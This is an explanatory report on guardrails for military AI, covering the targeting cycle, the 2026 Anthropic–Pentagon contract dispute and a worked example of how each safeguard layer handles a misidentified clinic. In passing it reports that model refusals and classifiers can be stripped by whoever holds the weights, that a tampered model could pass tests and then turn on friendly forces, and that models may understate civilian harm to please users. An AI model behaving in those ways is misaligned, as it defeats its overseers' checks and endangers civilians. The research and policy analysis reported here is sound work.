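# Guardrails on military AI: what they are, where they sit in the decision loop, and who is responsible for them

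## What a military decision loop is and how AI entered it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search surveillance data for possible targets, rank them and propose ways to strike them. Some weapons also pick their own targets once a person has switched them on. A guardrail is any technical, contractual, procedural or legal measure meant to limit an AI system's role in a decision, such as a contract clause, a software filter or a signature that an officer must give before anyone fires. How much a guardrail can do depends on where in the decision it acts.

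Military staffs treat a decision as a loop. They gather information, choose, act and look at the result, which informs the next decision. For decisions about whether to strike, the loop is a targeting cycle. US forces divide the fast version into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call this sequence the "kill chain", but it applies equally to non-lethal measures such as information operations, according to The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*. *JP 3-60* (2018), the US manual on joint targeting, places these steps within a longer cycle that includes one phase for the commander's decision and the assignment of forces, and another for planning and carrying out the mission.

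The manuals also distinguish deliberate targeting, which staffs plan ahead, from dynamic targeting, which handles targets that are found or change too late to be included in the plan. The difference is how much time the staff has. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* calls it a mistake to think that deliberate targeting is for buildings and dynamic targeting is for vehicles. The time available also determines how closely anyone can check what a machine has proposed.

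### One strike, step by step

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military AI by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes an invented but ordinary case that fits the six steps well.

Intelligence analysts ask the software to find targets in their area. It combines intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles and social media posts in which civilians mention unusual troop movements. It then produces a ranked list of targets. Each entry includes a confidence level, its sources and a collateral damage estimate, which forecasts the harm to nearby civilians and civilian buildings. Fixing a target then means establishing its exact location and confirming that it was correctly identified, and tracking it means keeping it in view.

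At the "target" step, an analyst picks an entry and requests options for striking it. The software pairs available aircraft or launchers with suitable munitions and looks for the combination with the least risk to civilians and friendly troops. The analyst then learns that the target is about to move and asks again, this time only for weapons already in the area. The one munition within reach has a larger blast radius, so the damage estimate changes. The commander, with the analyst and a military lawyer, must weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added danger to people nearby.

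If the commander approves, a crew engages the target. Afterwards the staff assesses what the weapon hit and whether to strike again, and uses the findings in the next search.

In this sequence, the only step that looks like a decision about force is the approval, which a person gives. By then, the software has already determined which vehicles are at the top of the list and which options the commander sees. A limit that applies only at approval does not affect those earlier choices.

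### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the person in the loop

The software in that example is a decision-support system, which analyzes data and recommends actions to a person who formally decides. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets after activation without any further step by an operator. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) uses this definition in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the definition. In the strike above, such a weapon would have gone from finding the vehicles to firing on them by itself.

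A person *in* the loop must approve each action, while a person *on* the loop watches and can stop it. For example, a sailor who stands ready to halt a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles on its own is on the loop. The directive classifies operator-supervised weapons of this kind as autonomous. It calls a weapon "semi-autonomous" if a person picks the target and the weapon only homes in on it.

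US policy does not require a person in the loop, though many people believe it does. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that Pentagon officials and think tanks often cite such a requirement, but the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has never contained one. People also routinely conflate semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous systems, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, written while an update of the directive was pending in 2026.

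The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* governs the design, purchase, testing, fielding and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but does not cover cyber capabilities or unarmed platforms. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that it does not cover decision-support systems either. The software that drew up the target list in their example therefore falls outside the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, even though it did much of the target selection.

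Which category a system belongs to depends on what engineers connect the AI model to and whose approval they build into the process, not on the model itself. Anthropic's Claude is a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to respond to requests in ordinary language, and it can summarize intelligence reports for an analyst. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit notes in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the same model could also identify a military target, determine that the conditions for attack are met and launch the weapon.

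### The people and bodies involved

The developer, the company that trains the model, comes first. Examples are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The developer's direct role can end early. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's role in deployment is limited to handing the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor.

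The integrator comes next. This is the contractor or military office that builds the model into a working system, as Palantir, a data-analysis company, does for the Maven Smart System. The integrator connects the model to radar, imagery and reports. Its design choices affect what an analyst sees and how much effort it takes to check what a recommendation is based on.

Procurement and testing offices handle these companies' models before troops use them. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic in July 2025, worth up to $200 million. A security agency had earlier cleared the company for top-secret work after vetting it for 18 months. Before each new Claude model enters operational use, cloud providers and the Pentagon test it with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behavior with baselines and human answers. The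 U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these evaluations.

The commander has the authority to order a strike. A military lawyer, called a judge advocate in the US military, advises on whether the strike would be lawful, but the commander makes the decision. "Operator" covers the people who handle the system directly, from the analyst who queries the target list to the crew that releases the weapon.

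Congress is furthest from any single strike, but it pays for these systems and writes the laws under which the Pentagon buys them. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, it also provided for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models.

### From image recognition to language models

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The project trained software to pick out objects in the footage, such as vehicles and buildings. Software of this kind cannot read an intercepted message or suggest which vehicle to strike first.

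That work grew into the broader Maven Smart System, command-and-control software that draws on satellites, drones, radar and intelligence reports and flags possible targets, including military vehicles and weapons stores. In May 2024, a five-year contract opened it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*).

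US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude, a language model, in November 2024 through a partnership with Palantir, according to the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* of March 2026. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security customers. Language models can process written reports and answer analysts' follow-up questions, so they extended AI from the "find" step into the steps where staffs compare targets and options.

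By March 2026 Maven relied on Claude to analyze the data it collected, according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026). Semafor also reported that the Pentagon would make Maven a "program of record", a status that eases its adoption across the forces. Responsibility for Maven would pass from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Pentagon's AI office, and troops would still approve the use of weapons, according to a Reuters report that Newsbeast relayed in *Πόλεμος με τη συμμετοχή της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*. US forces were already using Maven in the war with Iran, where it generated more than 1,000 strike options on the first day, according to NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'*.

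### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

As Claude was becoming part of the military decision loop, Anthropic and its largest military customer fell out over two lines in a contract. The events up to early March 2026 are largely undisputed, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set them out in detail.

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction in its usage policy, the contract terms that limit what customers may do with a model, and to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to remove all but two, those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. From December 4, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael traded emails and draft language. On January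 9, 2026, while they were still negotiating, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had written surveillance law without foreseeing what AI makes possible. Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" when he met Amodei on February 24, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Michael later went further, claiming that Anthropic had demanded a role in approving operational decisions. He based this on a December 4 meeting where, he said, the company's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict the operational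 chain beyond its usage policy.

At the end of the February meeting, Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk unless it accepted "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on February 27. That designation bars a supplier from certain national security contracts. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats seem inconsistent, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on February 26, but wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions."

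On February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. He signed the formal papers on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." The next day the Pentagon's chief information officer gave Pentagon components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

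Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on March 26. On April 8, the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the other statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, but put the case on a fast schedule. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) excerpts the order.

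In her final ruling on August 27, Lin decided for Anthropic, holding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company's speech and that the designation did not fit the statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. In its final ruling on September 25, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit decided against Anthropic by two votes to one, holding that the Pentagon had ample support for seeing a risk and had acted over a refused contract term. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the government was reading the law too broadly.

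Both rulings can stand because the two laws define the risk differently. Section 3252 concerns what "an adversary" may do to a system, while section 4713 covers "any person". The government-wide ban on Anthropic and the order for contractors to cut all ties with it are no longer in force, but the company is still excluded from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work on them. The Pentagon said in the autumn that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Maven.

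Anthropic asked the appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a thin basis for a forecast. The request appeared to still be pending on December 5, 2026.

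Neither court had to decide who should set limits on military AI. Anthropic presented its two restrictions as a judgment about what its product could safely do, and the Pentagon took them as a claim to control operations. People disagree about who should decide what an AI system may do in the targeting cycle, and who must then keep that limit working and answer for it when it fails. Some would leave the limits to commanders acting under existing law, and others would let the companies that train the models keep a few of their own. A third group would rely on legislatures and treaties, and a fourth would give responsibility to the designers and integrators who build the working system.

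## The kinds of guardrail and where each sits in the loop

Some guardrails are in place before anyone uses an AI system, because a developer trained them into the model or a testing office required them. Others apply while military staff choose and attack a target, and a few apply only after the weapon has hit. Contract terms and laws cannot stop a strike by themselves, so someone has to implement them through training, software or procedures.

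An invented case helps show what each layer can do. An army moved out of an ammunition storehouse at the edge of a town four years ago, and a medical charity turned the building into a clinic. The opposing force's intelligence database still lists it as a military storehouse. An analyst in that force asks a decision-support system for enemy supply sites in the district. The software finds the old record and links it to satellite images of trucks unloading crates, which actually contain medicine. It then puts the building on its target list with a confidence of 93 percent.

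### Before use

A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests or to answer them only in vague terms. During training, the developer rewards answers that turn down dangerous requests. This changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so any copy of the model is also trained to refuse.

Military users can run into such refusals often, because much of their work concerns violence. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) put 221 questions to 31 public models and three military ones. US Army veterans wrote the questions to be realistic but likely to trigger a refusal. GPT-5 Nano answered 1.5 percent of them, the lowest rate among the public models, and DeepSeek R1 answered 66.7 percent, the highest. Some models also gave a generic reply or changed the subject. The test overstates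 how often a soldier would meet a refusal in everyday work, and the researchers are from EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models. Still, the range shows that a soldier's chance of getting an answer depends heavily on the model.

A trained refusal can catch a harmful request only when the wording reveals a forbidden purpose, such as a plan to bomb a hospital. The analyst asked about supply sites, so any model that helps with targeting will help with this request. A model that refused all targeting work would have spared the clinic, but it would also have blocked every lawful strike.

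Anyone who holds the weights can also train or edit the refusals away. When FitzGerald and colleagues did this to a military model, its answer rate rose from 3 to 69.5 percent, while its scores on other military tasks fell by only 2 percent on average.

Testing and accreditation concern whether the system does its job well enough. A testing office first defines the job, such as finding military vehicles in overhead images of a certain region. It then collects cases with known answers and measures how often and in what ways the system gets them wrong. Verification means checking that the system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it suits its intended use. In an operational test, ordinary users then try the system under realistic conditions. If the results are good enough, an official accredits the system for that job. The system should be retested if its model or its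 job changes.

Directive 3000.09 requires "rigorous hardware and software verification and validation" of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons (quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*). That opinion piece, by a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, argues that officials should accredit models for specific uses rather than give them general approval.

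Narrow accreditation makes technical sense because a model may not work well in places unlike those it was trained on. The policy group ARI says a model trained on overhead images of Houston would do poorly on images of Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. Project Maven's image recognition had learned mainly from footage of the Middle East and Afghanistan, so it was of little use when US personnel tried to follow refugee movements in Ukraine after the Russian invasion. The project had to add satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. Software used in unfamiliar conditions gives more wrong answers but still gives them confidently, without slowing down or displaying an error message.

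The same reasoning applies to language models. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety test for military use, because a good score on a test for civilian chatbots is little evidence of how a model handles a targeting question.

Even a well-designed test leaves room for error. A system that gets all 300 test cases right could still have a true error rate of about 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Across 1,000 targets, that would be about ten mistakes. Testing can also miss deliberate sabotage. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that someone could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but turns against friendly forces under a particular condition.

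An ordinary test would not have saved the clinic, because the software found a record and matched it with an image, as it was supposed to. A tester who anticipated the problem could have included outdated records in the test cases and failed any system that did not flag their age.

The remaining choice before use is where the model runs. If it runs on remote servers, whoever operates them can log and filter every request, update the model or shut off access. Edge deployment puts the model on the weapon or a local device, so it keeps working when the enemy jams communications. ARI considers this the strongest military argument for autonomy, but nobody can call the weapon back without a link to it.

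Where the model runs affects whether a late correction reaches it in time, although location itself does not catch errors. Suppose the charity's coordinates reach headquarters an hour after a drone takes off. A system on a server can use them immediately, but a drone that has lost its link has only the data it carries, which is from yesterday.

### While the staff selects a target

Access permissions determine who may use the system and for what. They keep out strangers and people without the right training, but they do not stop an authorized person from making a mistake or an intruder with a stolen password from getting in. Mieke Eoyang, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, points out in Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails* that Chinese hackers have had success with stolen credentials. Permissions make no difference in the clinic case because the analyst is authorized to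 use the system.

Classifiers are separate programs that read a user's request or the model's reply and look for signs of a forbidden use. They are part of the safety stack, the software a developer runs around its model to detect or block such uses. A classifier can block a request, steer the model toward a safer answer or alert someone. Eoyang argues that the armed forces need to work out which requests call for which response. A soldier's request for help selling classified data might warrant an immediate report to the commander, while a question about how to kill an enemy may be routine.

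Classifiers are easier to remove than trained refusals because they sit outside the model. FitzGerald and colleagues therefore counted blank replies separately, presuming that classifiers had caused them. Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned blank replies to 12.8 percent of the veterans' questions. In the clinic case, a classifier would check a routine request and a reply about an ammunition store, and nothing in either text would trigger it.

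A confidence threshold removes weak candidates from the list. The software scores each entry, and the staff or the integrator sets a minimum score. If the scores are accurate, about 93 of every 100 entries with a score of 93 percent are correct and about seven are wrong. A minimum of 95 percent would have kept the clinic off the list, but it would also have excluded many genuine targets.

A high score can also be based on outdated evidence, because the score reflects how well the evidence fits the patterns the model has learned. In this case, an old record of a storehouse fit very well with a new picture of trucks with crates, so the outdated record raised the score.

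Many procedures therefore call for a second source. How much this helps depends on whether the two sources could be wrong for the same reason. If each mislabels one building in ten and their errors are unrelated, both will mislabel the same building about once in a hundred times. If both take their labels from the same database, the figure remains one in ten. In the clinic case, the satellite image shows only trucks and crates. The idea that the crates hold ammunition came from the old record, so the image does not independently confirm it.

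A better second source would be a recent photograph of the entrance or a call to the office that coordinates aid groups. The Intercept (2026), reporting on a strike on an Iranian school, quotes a similar description of good practice, in which staffs corroborate the target with other intelligence, then examine the target and the civilians around it in as close to real time as they can.

Staffs also compare each target with a no-strike list of places they must not attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) explains how US commands build theirs. Every site in the military's main intelligence database has a code for its function. A command starts its list by pulling all records with certain codes, such as those for schools, dams and places of worship. Medical clinics have their own code and belong to the most sensitive category. The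 staff must check each target against the latest version of the list before an attack.

This check would not protect the clinic, because the database lists it as a storehouse and the search for medical codes never finds it. Both lists come from that database, so the same error put the building on the target list and kept it off the no-strike list. Comparing the lists would not reveal the error.

US forces made a mistake of this type in 1999, when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. They had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency several hundred yards away. An intelligence database did not have the embassy in its correct location, so checking the target list against it produced no warning, according to FAS's *May 2000 News* (2000). George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress that the database also did not show that planners had the wrong location for the arms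 agency, as USINFO's *CIA Director Tenet on Accidental Bombing of China Embassy* (1999) records.

Information from outside can fill gaps in the list. The Joint Chiefs of Staff urge other government agencies and coalition partners to report the places where they operate. If a site is in danger, a command may add it to the list before anyone has verified it. If the charity had passed on the clinic's coordinates and someone had entered them, the check would have shown a clinic at the site of the supposed storehouse.

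### Estimating the harm to civilians

Next, US analysts estimate collateral damage, working through up to five levels using the method in the same instruction. At the first level they draw a zone around the target, wide enough to cover the effects of nearly any non-nuclear weapon in the US arsenal. If the zone contains no civilian buildings or other protected sites, the estimate is "low" and they can stop. If it does, they redraw it for specific weapons, fuses and angles of attack to make it smaller. At the fifth level they estimate how many civilians would die or be injured.

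The size of the zone allows for two kinds of inaccuracy. One is how far the weapon may land from its aiming point, and the other is how far the target may be from its recorded position. Analysts combine them with this formula:

total error = √(delivery error² + location error²)

A delivery error of 3 meters and a location error of 4 meters combine to give a total error of 5 meters. Each figure is a radius within which the error should fall in 90 percent of cases. None of them accounts for the possibility that the target was misidentified, such as when the coordinates are exact but the building is a clinic.

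That gap matters because, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff note in the instruction, most collateral damage incidents come from misidentified targets. The estimate assumes that someone else has identified the target correctly. Analysts count the civilians inside a target that has both military and civilian uses, but a record that reads "military storehouse" gives them no reason to do so. The estimate for the clinic could therefore be "low" even when the waiting room is full. The method also leaves out passersby nobody could predict, weapon malfunctions, and secondary explosions.

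The instruction's limit on the age of images might still save the clinic. The images behind an estimate should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if the commander grants a waiver and nothing suggests that the area has changed. A recent image could show an ambulance or a line of patients, but the analyst is mainly looking at the buildings around the target. The rule also doesn't require anyone to update the database.

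The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) refers to a newer edition of the instruction, dated July 2024, so some details may differ now. According to the syllabus, analysts qualify in a five-day course and must score at least 80 percent on each of two exams. The lesson on automated estimation software comes after the exams and does not count toward them, so analysts can qualify without showing that they can spot the software's mistakes. Rosen and Anderson-Samways raise a related concern that AI models may understate the expected harm because their answers tend to match what users want to hear.

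The 2015 edition also provided for a casualty limit for each operation, and if an estimate exceeded it, the decision went to a higher level of command. The Pentagon dropped the limit from its doctrine in 2018 and maintains that its estimation process is rigorous without one, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told the same outlet that having such a limit means people must discuss acceptable losses. The limit would have made no difference for the clinic, since an estimate of zero cannot exceed any limit.

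A more direct remedy is a warning that appears when a record is old. US forces reportedly had such warnings before a strike on February 28, 2026 that hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed scores of children. The building had once belonged to a military base. Between 2013 and 2016 it gained a fence, three public entrances and a painted sports field, according to Just Security, but US target data still labeled it as part of the base. Officers reportedly did not compare that label with current images. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three unnamed sources who told CNN that the software used to develop targets contained alerts about outdated intelligence, and that officials ignored them for the sake of speed. If that account is right, the alerts worked as designed but did not prevent users from proceeding.

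### From approval to impact

Human approval can catch a strike that would be unlawful, would do too much harm for what it achieves, or is based on weak evidence. Errors that don't show in the file are much harder to catch. In the clinic example, the file lists an ammunition store, 93 percent confidence, no match on the no-strike list and a low damage estimate. Approving the strike would be reasonable on those facts. An officer who asked for the date of the record could stop it, but how often people ask such questions under pressure has to be judged from the evidence on human approval.

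Other people's doubts also have to reach the officer. The Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that a mid-level CIA officer repeatedly questioned the choice of building before the Belgrade bombing, but neither the CIA nor the US military's European Command acted on the concerns.

ARI proposes that Congress require weapons that could fire without approval to pause for at least five seconds so that a person can step in, with exceptions for urgent defense. The group cites research indicating that people need about three seconds to form even a basic picture of a situation. Five seconds might be enough to notice that the "missile" on a screen is a passenger plane, but it is not enough to find out that a storehouse has become a clinic.

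Limits on area, time and target type restrict what a weapon can do after activation. *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles* (Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues) describes an imaginary base facing car-bomb attacks. Its commander installs guns that can fire automatically, but only inside a target zone that people have defined beforehand, and only after a guard gives the order. The zone keeps the guns from firing at traffic down the road, but it does not protect a bystander who walks into it, and in this scenario the base's own staff cannot always stay out. A zone around the storehouse would also contain the clinic, and a limit to "buildings" would still allow the strike.

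Aborting an attack is the last chance to prevent a mistake. A crew may be able to hold fire, steer a weapon away or disarm it in flight. This can catch errors that become visible late, as long as someone is watching, the link works and enough time remains. A crew with live video of the clinic might see patients at the door and call off the attack, but a missile already launched without a data link would still fly to its coordinates.

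The controls for stopping a weapon can fail when the people using them don't understand or remember how they work. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air defense battery hit a friendly aircraft. The Army then told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before any launch. Later, an officer ordered launchers to "ready" as a precaution. The change caused the system to fire automatically, which led to a second friendly-fire incident. According to the account that ARI cites, the officer either did not know the system would do this or forgot.

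### After the strike

Guardrails that act after a strike can prevent later mistakes. Logs record what the system received, what it recommended and who approved the recommendation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to keep these records in a form that people can read, including the model's written reasoning, and to name one accountable person for each engagement. With a good log, an investigator could trace the clinic's place on the target list back to a four-year-old database entry. But a log covers only what passed through the system, so it would not show that an aid worker had phoned in the clinic's location and that nobody had written it down.

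Damage assessment can reveal that a weapon missed or that civilians died, but it can also repeat the mistake that led to the strike. If a clinic was mistaken for a storehouse, someone who checks only whether the storehouse is gone will see rubble and may report a success. To discover the clinic, the staff have to ask what the building was and look at sources such as local news and hospital reports.

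Incident reports let others learn of a mistake they could also make. For AI systems, they can also reveal drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions move away from those in the training data. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) recommends that organizations watch for drift, collect incident reports and prepare to restore an earlier version of the software. Its recommendations are meant for clinical research, where a faulty model can usually be paused while people investigate. An armed force in the middle of a campaign may not be able to pause its model, especially if it no longer has the people to do the work by hand.

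Withdrawing the system altogether is the most drastic remedy. It helps if the model was at fault, but it would not have helped here, because a new model using the same uncorrected database would retrieve the same kind of outdated record for the next converted building.

### Who can change or disable each guardrail

People other than the person with formal authority over a guardrail can often get around it. Under the 2015 instruction, for example, only the regional commander or a delegate may normally change a site's status on the no-strike list. But the Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the coding of sites in the database behind the list, and troops under fire from a protected building may shoot back without waiting for an update. The table lists who has practical control of each layer. Where no written rule settles this, the entry is based on how such systems usually work.

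| Guardrail | Who can change it or switch it off | Effect on the clinic case |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Anyone who holds the model's weights | Passes the error on |
| Testing and accreditation | The testing office and the officials who set its standards | Passes it on, unless the tests included outdated records |
| Remote or edge deployment | The integrator and the military buyer | Affects only whether a late correction arrives |
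| Access permissions | System administrators | Passes it on |
| Classifiers | Whoever runs the servers or software around the model | Passes it on |
| Confidence threshold | The integrator, or the staff if the setting is open to them | Passes it on at 90 percent, stops it at 95 |
| Second source | The commander who sets the rule and the analysts who apply it | Can catch it if the source is independent |
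| No-strike list | The regional commander, and those who can edit the database | Passes it on, unless someone reported the clinic |
| Damage estimate | The commander, who can also waive the 90-day image rule | Passes it on, unless an analyst studies a recent image of the target itself |
| Warning about old records | The integrator, and any user who can dismiss it | Can catch it if someone acts on it |
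| Human approval | The commander and higher authorities | Can catch it if the officer asks how old the record is |
| Limits on area, time and target type | The engineers who build them and the planners who enter the settings | Passes it on |
| Means to abort | The crew, while the link works | Can catch it if the crew sees patients in time |
| Logs | System administrators | Too late, but can reveal the cause |
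| Damage assessment | The staff that carries it out | Too late, but can lead to a corrected record |
| Incident reports | The unit and its commanders | Too late, but can warn others |
| Withdrawal of the system | The military office in charge, or whoever controls the servers | Too late, and leaves the old record in place |

The layers that could have saved the clinic mostly depend on information from outside the old record, such as a fresh image, a call from the charity or a live view of the door. More checks that read the same record would have helped little. The armed forces and their integrators control nearly all the useful layers. The developer's own tools, trained refusals and classifiers, act on the user's request and the model's reply, both of which looked normal in this case. These tools are better at stopping a user who wants something forbidden than at correcting a misinformed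 one.

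## The view that commanders and the law should set the limits

The Pentagon holds that a company selling AI to the armed forces should have no say in how the forces use it, as long as the use is lawful. The argument begins with democratic authority. Americans elect the president, who commands the forces, and Congress, which funds them and can declare war. The Senate confirms the secretary of defense. Voters who dislike how these officials fight a war can elect someone else, but they cannot remove the chief executive of an AI company.

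In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, President Trump traced public trust in the military to an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" running from the democratic process to the troops. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, applied this principle to AI suppliers, arguing that private companies should not be able to dictate the terms of war to the government (O'Neill, 2026, *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*). Anthropic's chief executive had already conceded part of this when he wrote that military decisions belong to the department.

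The chain of command also assigns responsibility for each strike. A commander who orders one answers to a superior, can be removed from command for it and may face a court-martial. The employee who drafted a supplier's usage policy a year earlier doesn't know the target or the threat, and doesn't bear the consequences if the troops lose a fight.

The law of war applies to every strike, whatever tools the staff used to plan it. Attackers may aim only at military targets. They must take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and must hold back if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. Supporters can therefore argue that a company's limits either repeat the law, and so add nothing, or forbid something lawful that elected officials have chosen to allow. This argument doesn't cover limits based on what a product can reliably do, and Anthropic defended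 its restriction on autonomous weapons on that basis.

The last part of the argument is about safety in combat. The appeals court in Washington noted that restrictions trained into Claude had already stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract barred using Claude in an operation abroad. According to MeriTalk, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage". The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the court read the statute as concerned with what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever the supplier's reasons. Suppliers' limits also differ, so a soldier's options could depend on which company had won the contract.

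These arguments support refusing to buy a restricted model more clearly than they support punishing the seller. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon but accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. According to MeriTalk, Judge Lin, who ruled for Anthropic and called the record behind the government's measures "slim", left the Pentagon free to end the relationship by lawful means. Both sides accept that the Pentagon may insist on its terms and that a company may refuse them. They disagree about limits in a product that the armed forces already depend on.

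Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, also thinks developers have some responsibility. In June he said they must be careful about the "weaponization potential" of their models, according to *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026). He was talking about models with strong hacking abilities, such as Anthropic's Mythos. His two positions are compatible if developers are responsible for what they release and the armed forces are responsible for how they use it.

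### The January 2026 memo and "any lawful use"

Hegseth turned this view into orders in the AI strategy memo that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9. He told the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and started seven projects, each with six months to give a first demonstration. One of them, Agent Network, develops AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, to help manage battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, GenAI.mil, gives three million military and civilian staff access to leading models.

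The memo puts speed first. The Pentagon's AI office must get new models to the forces within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time to test a model separately for each job. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system's behavior matches what people want from it. He also set up a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute.

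The memo's section "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'" contains the orders that led to the clash with Anthropic. Hegseth ruled out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and gave the AI office 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until about July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The AI office must also align existing AI policy with the memo. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) took the order to imply that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

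The Pentagon used to mean something broader by "responsible AI". In 2020 it adopted five ethical principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Hegseth's section does not mention testing, civilians or human judgment. But it did not repeal the 2020 principles, and Directive 3000.09 still applies them to weapons that use AI.

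An "any lawful use" clause removes the supplier's contractual right to forbid a lawful use. It does not make any use lawful or show that the model can do the job well. If the Pentagon had such a clause for a model that could not distinguish tanks from tractors, the testing office would still have to keep that model out of a tank-hunting drone.

A developer's signature does not change the software either, so a model trained to refuse certain requests will still refuse them. To address this, the White House memorandum of June orders agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, although they may grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring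 (2026) reads this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

If suppliers may not set limits, more depends on the limits the Pentagon sets itself. The main ones for weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), expanded the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart for deciding which weapons need special approval. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision made the review process clearer without placing major new limits on autonomous weapons.

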